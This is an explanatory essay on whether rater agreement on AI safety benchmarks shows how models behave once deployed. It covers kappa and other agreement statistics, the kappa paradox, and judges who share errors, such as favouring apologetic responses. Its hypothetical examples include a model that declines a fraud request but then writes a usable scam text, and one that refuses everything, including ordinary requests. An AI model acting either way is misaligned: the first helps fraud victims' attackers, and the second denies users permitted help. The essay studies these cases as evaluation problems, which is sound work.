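# Whether rater agreement on AI safety benchmarks shows that they measure deployment behaviour

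## What a safety benchmark records and what is claimed for it

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to measure unsafe behaviour in AI models. Some benchmarks test whether a chatbot produces abuse or stereotypes, and others test whether it helps with requests it should refuse. A rater decides whether each response is acceptable. The rater may be a person or a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge. Researchers often have more than one rater label the same responses and report how closely the labels match.

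*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores of this kind shape evaluations before release, procurement guidelines and model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model). A reader who sees a good safety score backed by high rater agreement may conclude that the model will behave well once people use it, but that conclusion requires several inferences beyond what the raters did.

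### One item, from prompt to score

A hypothetical benchmark of 200 prompts is presented as a measure of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. One prompt is a request for a text message that appears to come from a bank and gets the recipient to tap a link. The model replies that it cannot help with fraud, but then adds a sample message "for staff training" that would work as a fraudulent text.

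Two raters read the reply. Under their guidelines, they mark a response "unsafe" if it helps with a harmful request. One marks it unsafe because the sample is ready to send, and the other marks it safe because the model declined and offered training material instead. A third rater breaks the tie by choosing "unsafe", which becomes the resolved label, and the item counts as a failure in the score.

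Suppose the first two raters gave matching labels to 182 of the 200 responses (168 safe and 14 unsafe). Inter-rater agreement, or how often different raters give the same response the same label, is then 91%. The third rater labelled 8 of the 18 disputed responses safe and 10 unsafe, so 176 responses count as safe. The model's score, which is the share of responses the raters judged safe, is therefore 88%. Agreement measures only how consistent the raters are, so they could agree perfectly about a model that failed every item.

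The score also depends on the rule for settling disagreements between raters. With the same labels, the model would have scored 84% if a response counted as safe only when both raters called it safe, and 93% if one rater was enough.

Real pipelines work similarly. HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks with a public leaderboard, has two LLM judges grade each response on a five-point rubric and averages their grades. It averages these over items to score each benchmark, then averages the benchmark scores to get one number for the model. For their analysis, Stewart and colleagues converted the averaged grades into passes and failures, counting a pass only where both judges gave full marks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that simple proportions were the main or only metric in 79% of 210 safety benchmarks.

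### The terms of the argument

A score's construct is the trait it is supposed to measure. In the invented benchmark, the construct is the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Nobody can observe that tendency directly, so the authors infer it from 200 responses and their own view of what those responses indicate.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement. It describes a process in which researchers begin with a broad concept, narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules, and only then take measurements. It argues that AI researchers often appear to jump from the concept straight to the instruments. The two raters of the bank-message item may both have read carefully and still disagreed, because no one had decided whether a refusal followed by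 usable help counts as a refusal. A third vote would produce a label but leave that question unanswered.

The California State Personnel Board's manual on staff selection, which draws on the professional standards for testing, defines reliability as the consistency of measurements when the testing procedure is repeated. Researchers could repeat a benchmark with other raters, with other prompts of the same kind, or with a second run of the same model on the same prompts. Inter-rater agreement is evidence only of consistency across raters. The definition doesn't require raters to be human, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) includes LLM judges among the raters whose consistency needs checking.

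*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a professional testing reference published jointly by the American Educational Research Association and other bodies, defines validity as how well evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a score. By this definition, it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying for which interpretation or use. The evidence might support reading the 88% as "this model refused more of these prompts than its predecessor did" but not as "this model will rarely write fraudulent texts for its users".

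Testing the second reading requires a criterion, an outcome outside the test that researchers can compare with its scores. Predictive validity is how well the scores forecast a criterion that researchers observe later. Caban notes that in AI evaluation, the question is whether a score predicts performance in deployment.

### Three meanings of deployment behaviour

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) defines deployment as the adoption and implementation of AI tools in users' settings. Deployment behaviour is therefore what a released model does in real use. The phrase covers at least three different things, and a benchmark score relates differently to each.

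Deployment behaviour can mean the response to a typical request. For example, a shop owner asks for a text reminding customers of an unpaid bill, and the model either writes a decent reminder or refuses because the request resembles a scam. The invented benchmark contains only prompts that a model ought to refuse, so a model that refused everything would score 100% even though it would be useless to the shop owner.

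Deployment behaviour can also mean the rate of misbehaviour in all traffic, such as the number of conversations in every 100,000 that contain a fraudulent message written by the model. This rate depends on the users as well as the model. Suppose the model helps with 12% of requests for such messages, as its benchmark score would suggest, and one conversation in 10,000 contains such a request. The rate is then 1.2 per 100,000 conversations. If the requests become ten times as common, the rate rises to 12 per 100,000, although the model and its score are unchanged. This calculation also assumes that real users word their requests as the benchmark does, and that the model never misbehaves in the kinds of conversation the benchmark leaves out. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) treat estimating such rates as a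 separate goal from stress-testing a model in rare situations.

Finally, it can mean harm to people. A fraudulent text does harm only if somebody sends it, a phone network lets it through, and a recipient believes it. One message that reaches a million phones may do more damage than a thousand that are never sent. Wallach and colleagues separate a system's behaviours from its impacts, such as causing its users to feel harmed. This difference is why halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm, as Yu and colleagues observe.

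These quantities can move in opposite directions. A model update might cut the number of fraudulent messages and make the remaining ones more convincing, so the rate falls while the losses grow. A claim that a benchmark "reflects deployment behaviour" is therefore too vague to check until its author picks one as the criterion.

### From agreement to use in five steps

Stewart and colleagues use a scheme from measurement research that splits an inference into data, claim and warrant. For a refusal benchmark the data are the passes and failures on each item. The claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant is whatever entitles a reader to go from the data to the claim. The route from rater agreement to behaviour in use needs several warrants, which are easier to see when the route is written out:

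1. The raters agree. In the invented benchmark two people gave matching labels to 182 of 200 responses. This is an observation, and the label sheets are all the evidence it needs.
2. So the labels are reproducible. Other raters with the same guidelines would label the responses in the same way. To show this, the authors need fresh raters, since two colleagues who settled the hard cases over lunch may agree with each other and with nobody else.
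3. So the labels are correct. A response marked "safe" really gives no help with fraud. The evidence has to come from outside the group of raters, for instance from fraud investigators who judge whether the sample text would deceive anyone. Both raters might have stopped reading at "I cannot help with that" in dozens of responses, and every one of those errors would count as agreement.
4. So the score measures the named trait. The 88% reflects a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and not, say, a habit of refusing whenever the word "bank" appears. Here the evidence concerns the items: whether they cover the trait, and whether something else drives the responses to them.
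5. So the trait shows itself in use. A model with a higher score misbehaves less after release, in whichever of the three senses the claim intends. Only observations of released models, or a substitute that someone has checked against such observations, can support this.

Each step needs its own evidence. A thousand additional raters would strengthen the case that the labels are reproducible, but would not help show whether real users ask for fraudulent messages in the benchmark's wording. Under the American Educational Research Association's standards for tests in general, strong support for one part of an interpretation does not reduce the need to support the others. Caban gives an example from the testing of AI agents, where a language model often plays the user. If the simulated user does not behave like real users, judges can agree perfectly about the resulting conversations and still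 have measured the wrong thing.

Doubts about the inferences also compound. If each of the four has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 66% chance. Caban makes a similar calculation for three stages of an evaluation. Losses of 30% in writing the tasks, 20% in simulating the users and 25% in judging the results leave at most 42% of the valid signal. He presents the model as a heuristic that assumes the losses are independent, and it is hard to see what common unit could measure losses at such different stages. The figure is best taken as an illustration of how several tolerable weaknesses can add up to a serious one.

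The published evidence causes most concern about the later steps. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that benchmark scores and safety metrics can improve while the properties they stand for remain uncertain. Wallach and colleagues hold that an instrument with adequate validity in one context may lack it in another, so researchers have to re-examine validity whenever the context changes. Under the professional standards, as the California State Personnel Board reports them, anyone who uses a test in a way that no one has validated must justify the new use, if necessary with new evidence. A company that cites a published refusal benchmark as grounds for releasing a customer-service bot has this duty, however carefully the benchmark was designed.

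A more direct way to support the last step would be to compare benchmark scores with how models behave after release. If scores from many models tracked their rates of misbehaviour, the scores would support a forecast even if people still disagreed about which trait the benchmark measures. Rater agreement would add little to this argument.

### What five benchmark developers reported

Some of the people who build safety benchmarks have doubts about the last step. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had experience developing or maintaining safety benchmarks for generative AI. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, held semi-structured video interviews of about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. One participant worked in academia, on mental health. The other four worked in industry, on evaluation methodology,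 bias and toxicity, human well-being, and pluralism, and two of them had substantial experience in both academia and industry. Three of the researchers coded the transcripts and developed the themes together.

The participant with the longest experience, more than ten years, called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". He considered validity "an extremely high bar" and was glad that people had at least tried to address reliability. He had found serious disagreement between raters even in much-cited image-classification benchmarks, where the right answer is easier to establish than in safety. The academic participant said that clinical experts needed training sessions, large group discussions and several rounds of labelling to reach acceptable agreement. This work may well improve the labels, but experts who missed the discussions might not choose the same labels.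 Not all the developers saw low agreement as a defect, and some took it as a sign that people hold different views of safety.

The participants said that safety benchmarks are for measuring progress, comparing models across the industry and holding developers to account. But those in industry said that their companies did not use published benchmarks in the safety evaluations they needed for consequential decisions. They relied instead on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), user logs and user feedback. One benchmark developer had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but still did not know whether anyone had adopted it. Four of the five benchmark developers had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to.

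Five interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, which they drew mainly from their own professional networks, and the risk that people describing their own work want to appear competent. No participant reported comparing benchmark scores with behaviour after release and finding a mismatch. Their complaints included prompts leaking into training data and all the leading models reaching near-perfect scores, either of which could lead a company to drop a benchmark that once predicted behaviour well. The interviews do show that at least some people who know how safety benchmarks are made, and who work hard on rater agreement or want others to, use different evidence when they have to judge a deployed system. Two of their sources, user logs and user feedback, come from deployment itself.

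## What agreement statistics measure

The 91% in the invented benchmark is raw agreement, the share of labels that match. It is easy to compute, but raters would agree on some labels even if neither read the responses. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, gives the example of two coders who each pick 10% of patients at random and label them depressed. They agree on about 82% of patients, since both choose "not depressed" for 81% and "depressed" for 1%. Several other statistics correct for chance agreement, and each suits a different arrangement of raters and labels.

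### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is for two raters who both label every item:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own proportion of "safe" and "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

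In the invented benchmark, suppose the 18 disputed responses split evenly, so that each rater called 23 of the 200 responses unsafe. Raters labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 79.6% of responses. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796), or 0.56. Although the raters agreed on 91% of responses, they achieved only a little over half of the agreement available beyond chance.

### Statistics for other rating designs

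Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Every item needs the same number of raters, but they don't have to be the same people. For each item, the researcher calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. If two raters choose "safe" and a third chooses "unsafe", one of the three pairs agrees, so the item contributes one-third. The average over all items is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is calculated from the proportion of each label across all ratings, and the rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's.

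Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. James (2026) recommends it in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research, because it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with ordered or numerical scales. For example, on a five-point harm scale, a researcher can count a four-point gap as 16 times as serious as a one-point gap.

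Krippendorff's alpha depends on the type of scale the analyst assumes. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example in which four observers rate 12 items on a five-value scale, with 7 of the 48 ratings missing. For the same ratings, alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

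Alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa when two raters give complete, unordered labels, although James describes them as mathematically equivalent. In a ten-item example from Krippendorff, alpha is 0.095 and Cohen's kappa works out to 0.091. Cohen's formula uses each rater's own label proportions, whereas alpha pools them and adjusts for sample size.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is used for numerical grades. It estimates the share of variance in the grades that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. An ICC of 0.80 means that an estimated 80% of the variance comes from differences between items.

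Different versions of the ICC can give different values for the same grades. Some measure whether raters give the same grade, while others measure only whether their grades rise and fall together. If one judge always graded one point lower than another, the second kind of ICC would be a perfect 1, even though replacing one judge with the other would change every model's score. Versions also differ in whether they describe the reliability of one rater's grades or of the average of several raters' grades. HELM Safety averages the grades of two LLM judges, so the reliability of the average is the relevant measure for its scores. If the ICC for a single judge were 0.50, the ICC for the average of two would be 0.67.

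| Statistic | Type of label | Raters it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Categories | Any pair, with no correction for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | The same two raters for every item |
| Weighted kappa (gives partial credit for near misses) | Ordered categories | The same two raters for every item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | The same number for every item, not necessarily the same people |
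| Krippendorff's alpha | Any scale | Two or more, and the number can vary between items |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical grades | Two or more, with a version to match the design |

### Why rare harm lowers kappa

Two samples can have the same raw agreement and very different kappas. In the table below, two raters label two samples of 1,000 responses each and disagree on 40 responses in each sample.

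| | Balanced sample | Mostly safe sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose "harmful" | 480 | 20 |
| Both raters choose "safe" | 480 | 940 |
| Only the first rater chooses "harmful" | 20 | 20 |
| Only the second rater chooses "harmful" | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 92.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | 0.48 |

In the balanced sample, each rater calls half the responses harmful, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.92. In the mostly safe sample, each rater calls 4% of responses harmful, so chance agreement is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.3%. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48.

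Kappa differs between the two samples because it is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreements to the number expected by chance. Random labelling would produce 500 disagreements in the balanced sample, so the 40 observed are a small fraction of that. In the mostly safe sample, it would produce only about 77, so 40 is more than half.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It depends on prevalence, the share of cases in a given set that show the behaviour. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, studies of two raters and two categories found that it arises when one outcome is very common or when a rater strongly favours one label. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative. If the raters above had agreed that 960 responses were safe but never that one was harmful, raw agreement would still be 96% but kappa would be −0.02.

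Switching to a statistic for more than two raters doesn't remove the problem. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes it as shared by all kappa-like measures, and *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability* found it in Fleiss' kappa when three observers assessed animal welfare.

Some statisticians regard this as a fault in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out their two main objections. The first is that raters may choose "safe" for most responses because they correctly recognise that most are safe, and kappa's chance correction ignores that skill. The second is that the correction treats raters as if they were always guessing, which is unrealistic.

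The two samples above illustrate the first objection. Suppose each rater correctly labels 98% of harmful responses and 98% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If 500 of the 1,000 responses are truly harmful, the expected counts almost exactly match the balanced sample. If only 20 are truly harmful, they almost exactly match the mostly safe sample. The same two raters, equally accurate in both cases, would get a kappa of 0.92 in the first and 0.48 in the second.

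But the lower figure also reflects a real problem. A rater who is wrong about 2% of the 980 safe responses mislabels about 20 as harmful, which is as many as there are harmful responses. Each rater in the mostly safe sample therefore confirms only half of the other's "harmful" labels, compared with 96% in the balanced sample. This matters to anyone who wants to collect the harmful responses and study them, and the raw agreement of 96% doesn't reveal it.

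James describes an alternative called Gwet's AC1, which uses a different formula for chance agreement and is more stable when labels are unbalanced. Of the two samples above, the mostly safe one has an AC1 of 0.96 and the other 0.92, even though raters agree much less often about which responses are harmful in the mostly safe sample. A single statistic can't summarize both facts, so the best solution is to publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

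This matters in safety evaluation, where one label often dominates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that in some of its settings the judges almost never recorded a refusal. It therefore reports raw agreement beside alpha and pairwise kappas, to help distinguish inconsistent judging from the effects of unbalanced labels. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three LLM judges annotated responses for three categories of treatment advice, and the average kappa was only 0.118. In one category, raw agreement was high but kappa was low because the labels were so unbalanced. Imbalance was probably not the only cause of the low average, since the judges also applied the labels at significantly different rates despite receiving identical prompts.

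### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often describe agreement between raters as "substantial" or "almost perfect", terms from a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On that scale, kappas up to 0.20 are slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Caban says the scale was developed for behavioural science with human raters and has no special authority in AI evaluation. James adds that its thresholds are not universally accepted even for ordinary annotation.

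Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. He suggested discounting conclusions when the coefficient is below 0.67, drawing tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and drawing definite ones only above 0.80. Hallgren explains that Krippendorff based these figures on his own work in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media, and recognised that acceptable levels would vary with the method and the research question. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model is deployed, but he offers no data showing that evaluations meeting these thresholds lead to better decisions than those that fall below them.

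The kappa of 0.48 for the mostly safe sample is moderate on the Landis and Koch scale and too low to use on Krippendorff's. The kappa of 0.92 for the balanced sample passes every threshold, though the same raters could have produced both values. A benchmark developer who needs a kappa above 0.80 may therefore get it by measuring agreement on a sample with more harmful responses, without training the raters better.

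None of these figures is a threshold for validity, because none of the formulas uses the correct labels. If both raters had swapped the two labels on every item, the balanced sample would still have a kappa of 0.92. Caban worries that his own thresholds could become "compliance checkboxes" and says that meeting one does not guarantee a valid measurement.

### Agreement figures from current benchmarks

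*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable dynamics in AI, reports agreement both among people and between people and an LLM judge. Its developers recruited six annotators, who worked in three pairs. Both members of each pair labelled the same 30 model responses, so the check covered 90 responses in all. Each response came with one violation from the benchmark's rubric, and the annotator decided whether the response was an instance of it. The figures therefore measure agreement on a yes-or-no question about a violation somebody else had picked out. They don't show whether the annotators would have found the same violations by themselves.

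The paired annotators agreed on 88.9% of responses, with a kappa of 0.76. The LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71. *EUDAIMONIA* concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other.

This conclusion is quite uncertain because there are so few responses. Treating the 90 responses as a single sample gives a rough 95% confidence interval for the human kappa of about 0.62 to 0.90, which extends from below Krippendorff's lower cut-off to well above his upper one. The 180 comparisons with the judge also involve only 90 different responses, because two people labelled each one.

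The published raw agreement of 88.9% and kappa of 0.76 imply chance agreement of about 54%, as expected if roughly a third or two-thirds of the labels were "violation". This is close to the balanced sample above. If each annotator mislabelled about 6% of violations and 6% of non-violations, independently of their partner, they would produce the observed raw agreement. In a sample where only 2% of responses were violations, the same annotators would still agree 89% of the time, but their kappa would be about 0.2.

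*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three LLM judges with a human consensus on responses to users who show signs of psychosis. The seven criteria include whether a response stigmatises the user or validates a delusion. The kappas, averaged over 25 runs, were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so a judge's average doesn't show whether it often departs from the human labels on a particular criterion.

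These figures are not comparable with the agreement between *EUDAIMONIA*'s paired annotators, because agreement with a single consensus label does not show how far the people behind it agreed with each other. The evaluation used kappa partly because its designers expected most judgments to be negative and considered kappa robust to unbalanced labels. The literature on the kappa paradox gives reason to doubt that robustness. A kappa of 0.34 on one criterion could mean that the judge applied the criterion badly, or that the criterion was rarely relevant and a few disagreements lowered kappa sharply. The counts for that criterion would be needed to tell which.

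Some agreement figures in papers about safety benchmarks measure agreement about the benchmarks themselves, not about model responses. For *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders from outside the research team read the documentation of 11 published benchmarks. They scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions, such as whether it tests how a model handles unclear requests. Raw agreement was 92% and kappa was 0.85, though kappa for the unclear-requests dimension alone was 0.577. The 0.85 supports the paper's description of what the benchmarks contain, but it is not evidence about the labels in any of them.

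### Caban's survey of evaluation papers

These papers at least report a chance-corrected statistic. In August 2026, Caban published a survey of 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools or software. For each paper, he recorded the agreement statistic, the raters, the rating scale, and whether the statistic suited that design.

He counted 26 papers that reported no chance-corrected statistic. By his own coding, the total should be 31, because another five papers reported only raw agreement, which does not correct for chance. Another 11 used a statistic that he judged unsuitable, and two used a suitable one without a threshold or rationale. The remaining 11 papers, or 20%, met his standard.

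The most common mismatch was treating an ordered scale as unordered. Caban cites a 2022 red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues, which reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 for ratings on a five-point scale. Fleiss' kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 1 and 5, so a statistic for ordered ratings might have given quite a different result. Four other papers applied agreement statistics to repeated runs of a single model, so their figures describe how stable one rater is rather than agreement between raters.

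The 80% describes only the 55 papers Caban chose to illustrate different kinds of practice, not the whole field. He also defined some of his nine categories by the pattern he expected to find in them, such as benchmarks whose statistic doesn't fit their design and benchmarks with automated grading. Five of the papers, including James's guide to agreement statistics, involved no rating study, so they had no agreement to report. Excluding them gives 78%, which Caban considers more defensible. Several others also have no second rater, because their benchmarks score agents with a fixed rule, such as checking the final state of a database.

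Caban was also the only human coder. To check his work, he had three LLMs, from NVIDIA, Google and Alibaba, code the full text of every paper. The four raters agreed well about which statistic each paper reported, with an alpha of 0.834. They agreed much less about whether its use was correct, with an alpha of 0.549, which Caban acknowledges is below even the 0.67 he asks of exploratory work. Their estimates of the share of papers with a problem ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the LLMs gave as evidence did not appear in the papers they were coding.

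The survey is therefore good evidence that many prominent papers on AI agents omit a chance-corrected statistic, but weaker evidence about how many choose the wrong one. It gives little idea of how common either problem is among safety benchmarks, because its category for safety, human feedback and preference studies contains only eight papers. None of the eight met the survey's standard.

### Whether rotating raters make kappa invalid

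Caban says that using Cohen's kappa when the raters change from item to item gives a "mathematically invalid" result, since its chance correction assumes two fixed raters. This affects many evaluations, because crowdsourced workers and pools of LLM judges often take turns rating items.

The statistical literature supports the rule as a guide to good practice. Hallgren says that Cohen's original kappa suits only designs in which exactly two coders rate every item, and that other variants exist for designs where the coders change. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both allow the coders to change. Researchers can also calculate Cohen's kappa separately for each pair, which Caban accepts. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* used this approach. Nine clinicians formed eight pairs, and each of 67 patients was randomly assigned to a pair for a diagnosis of personality disorder. The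 study calculated kappa only for the four pairs that saw the most patients, because the other four saw too few, 14 in total.

However, "mathematically invalid" is too strong for the common case in which a researcher puts all the pairs into one table. Suppose many different pairs had labelled the 1,000 responses in the balanced sample, and a spreadsheet listed each pair's labels in random order as "first rater" and "second rater". Fleiss' kappa would be the proper choice, but it and Cohen's kappa would both be 0.92. With two raters per item and two labels, the formulas differ only in chance agreement, by half the squared difference between the two columns' rates of "harmful" labels. If the rates were 4% and 6%, chance agreement would differ by 0.0002. Random ordering tends to keep the rates close, so in a large sample the two statistics will usually be almost equal.

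The choice between Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa matters more when the order of the columns is meaningful, such as when the first always contains a crowd worker's label and the second an expert's. In Krippendorff's ten-item example, one observer chose the first category for eight items and the other chose it for six. Cohen's kappa is 0.091 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.048.

Rotating raters can also produce misleading agreement figures, even with Fleiss' kappa. If one pair labels only prompts about weapons and another labels only prompts about cookery, the pooled kappa may be high because the two batches contain very different amounts of harm, even though each pair might agree no more often than chance within its own batch. Calculating kappa separately for each batch would show this if the batches are large enough.

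The rule has little effect on the survey's main result. In Caban's table of the 55 papers, only two of the 11 mismatches involve Cohen's kappa with changing raters. If both counted as correct, the share of papers with a problem would fall from 80% to 76%.

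## How raters can agree and still be wrong

Suppose two raters label 1,000 chatbot responses, and both call a response safe if it contains an apology and harmful if it doesn't. They agree on every response, so their kappa is 1. But they label a soup recipe with no apology harmful and a fraudulent text message safe if it begins with "I'm sorry, but". They agree because they use the same rule, and they would agree even if apologies had nothing to do with harm.

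Some LLM judges have a milder form of this habit. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, took responses to 576 safety-related prompts and paired each with a copy that had an apology added at the start. They asked 11 judges which of the two was safer. The right answer was always a tie, but nine of the judges clearly favoured the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference for it (wins minus losses) of 97 on a scale from −100 to 100. Command R preferred the original, with a score of −49.

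The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, in which the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding apologies to all of one model's responses raised its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges who agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to fool. This can be true of newer judges too, because if most of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by looking for apologies.

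### A ceiling without a floor

Disagreement does limit accuracy. If every response has one correct label, two raters who disagree can't both be right. The raters in the invented benchmark therefore made at least 18 errors on the 18 disputed responses, an average error rate of at least 4.5% per rater across the benchmark. Their agreement on the other 182 responses doesn't set a maximum error rate, since both raters could be wrong about any number of them, from none to all.

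*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports that LLM judges are poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit harms such as violence. In a study without reference labels, inconsistent labels on financial advice would be good evidence that some of them are wrong, but consistent labels on violence would be weaker evidence that they are right, because judges can make the same mistake.

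Classical test theory has a similar result for scores. Suppose researchers have benchmark scores for many models and also a criterion, such as each model's rate of misbehaviour after release. The reliability of each measure is the share of its variance across models that comes from real differences, not random error. If the random errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

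A true correlation can't be greater than 1, so the observed correlation can't be greater than the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, the maximum is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. More consistent labels would raise this maximum, but the observed correlation could still be zero, because the true correlation could be zero. The apology raters would give models highly reliable scores that might have no relation to harm.

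The ceiling no longer holds if the two measures share errors. Suppose a company uses one LLM judge to grade both the benchmark responses and a sample of real conversations. If the judge is too lenient towards responses that apologise, models that apologise a lot will look safe on both measures. This leniency could push the observed correlation above 0.72.

### What averaging removes

The reliability in this formula is that of a model's average score, whereas kappa measures agreement on single labels, and the two can differ widely. Suppose that models produce harmful responses at rates averaging 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that every rater mislabels 10% of responses at random. For a typical model, two raters would have a kappa of 0.39. But a score based on one rater's labels would have a reliability of about 0.52 with 100 responses per model and about 0.92 with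 1,000.

The scores would still misestimate the rate of harmful responses. A model with a true rate of 10% would score 18%, because the rater would wrongly flag a tenth of the safe responses and miss a tenth of the harmful ones. But the scores would usually still rank the models correctly, because the same error rates apply to every model.

Shared errors can also change how models rank. Suppose two models each give harmful responses to 20% of prompts. The first adds an apology to half of its harmful responses, and the second never apologises. Raters who mistake an apology for a refusal will score the first model at 90% safe and the second at 80%. Adding more prompts, or more raters who make the same mistake, would make this false ten-point difference look more certain.

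### Where shared errors come from

Raters usually work from the same instructions, so any mistake in the instructions becomes a mistake in everyone's labels. Even the wording of the instructions can change the labels. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected responses from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled them under 12 prompts that defined harm the same way but differed in wording and structure. Depending on the prompt, it labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful. For GPT-4.1, the share varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

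If two judges receive the same prompt, its wording might make both of them stricter or more lenient, and their agreement would not reveal this. Zhang had no human labels and so could not say which prompt was most accurate. Much of the variation came from copyright requests, for which the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, so the result is weak evidence that wording matters much for other requests, such as those about chemical weapons.

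Judges can also learn the same idea of safety in training and apply it even when their instructions define safety differently. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges unusual definitions of safety and found that the judges were generally unlikely to change their labels to fit. If a service has an unusual policy, such as treating any request about alcohol as unsafe, several judges given that policy might still agree that a request for wine advice is safe.

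Raters can also agree on a wrong answer because they lack the same information. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 prompts containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, close to the end of the judges' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. The explanations gave no consistent benefit on a second set of prompts in four other languages, probably because most of the judges already knew the regional terms. Two careful human raters who see only the last message of a conversation can likewise both miss a threat that depends on the first message.

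### How much a panel of judges adds

Some evaluations use several LLM judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. This works less well if the judges make the same mistakes. Researchers often summarise the loss with an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which falls more slowly as n grows if the errors are correlated.

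Choosing judges from different model families reduces the number of errors they share, but many remain. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The full panel of 21 judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors overlapped more among recent models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.60, so the three were equivalent to only 1.37 independent judges. Individual judges matched the reference choice on 71% of pairs on average, while their majority vote matched it on 68%.

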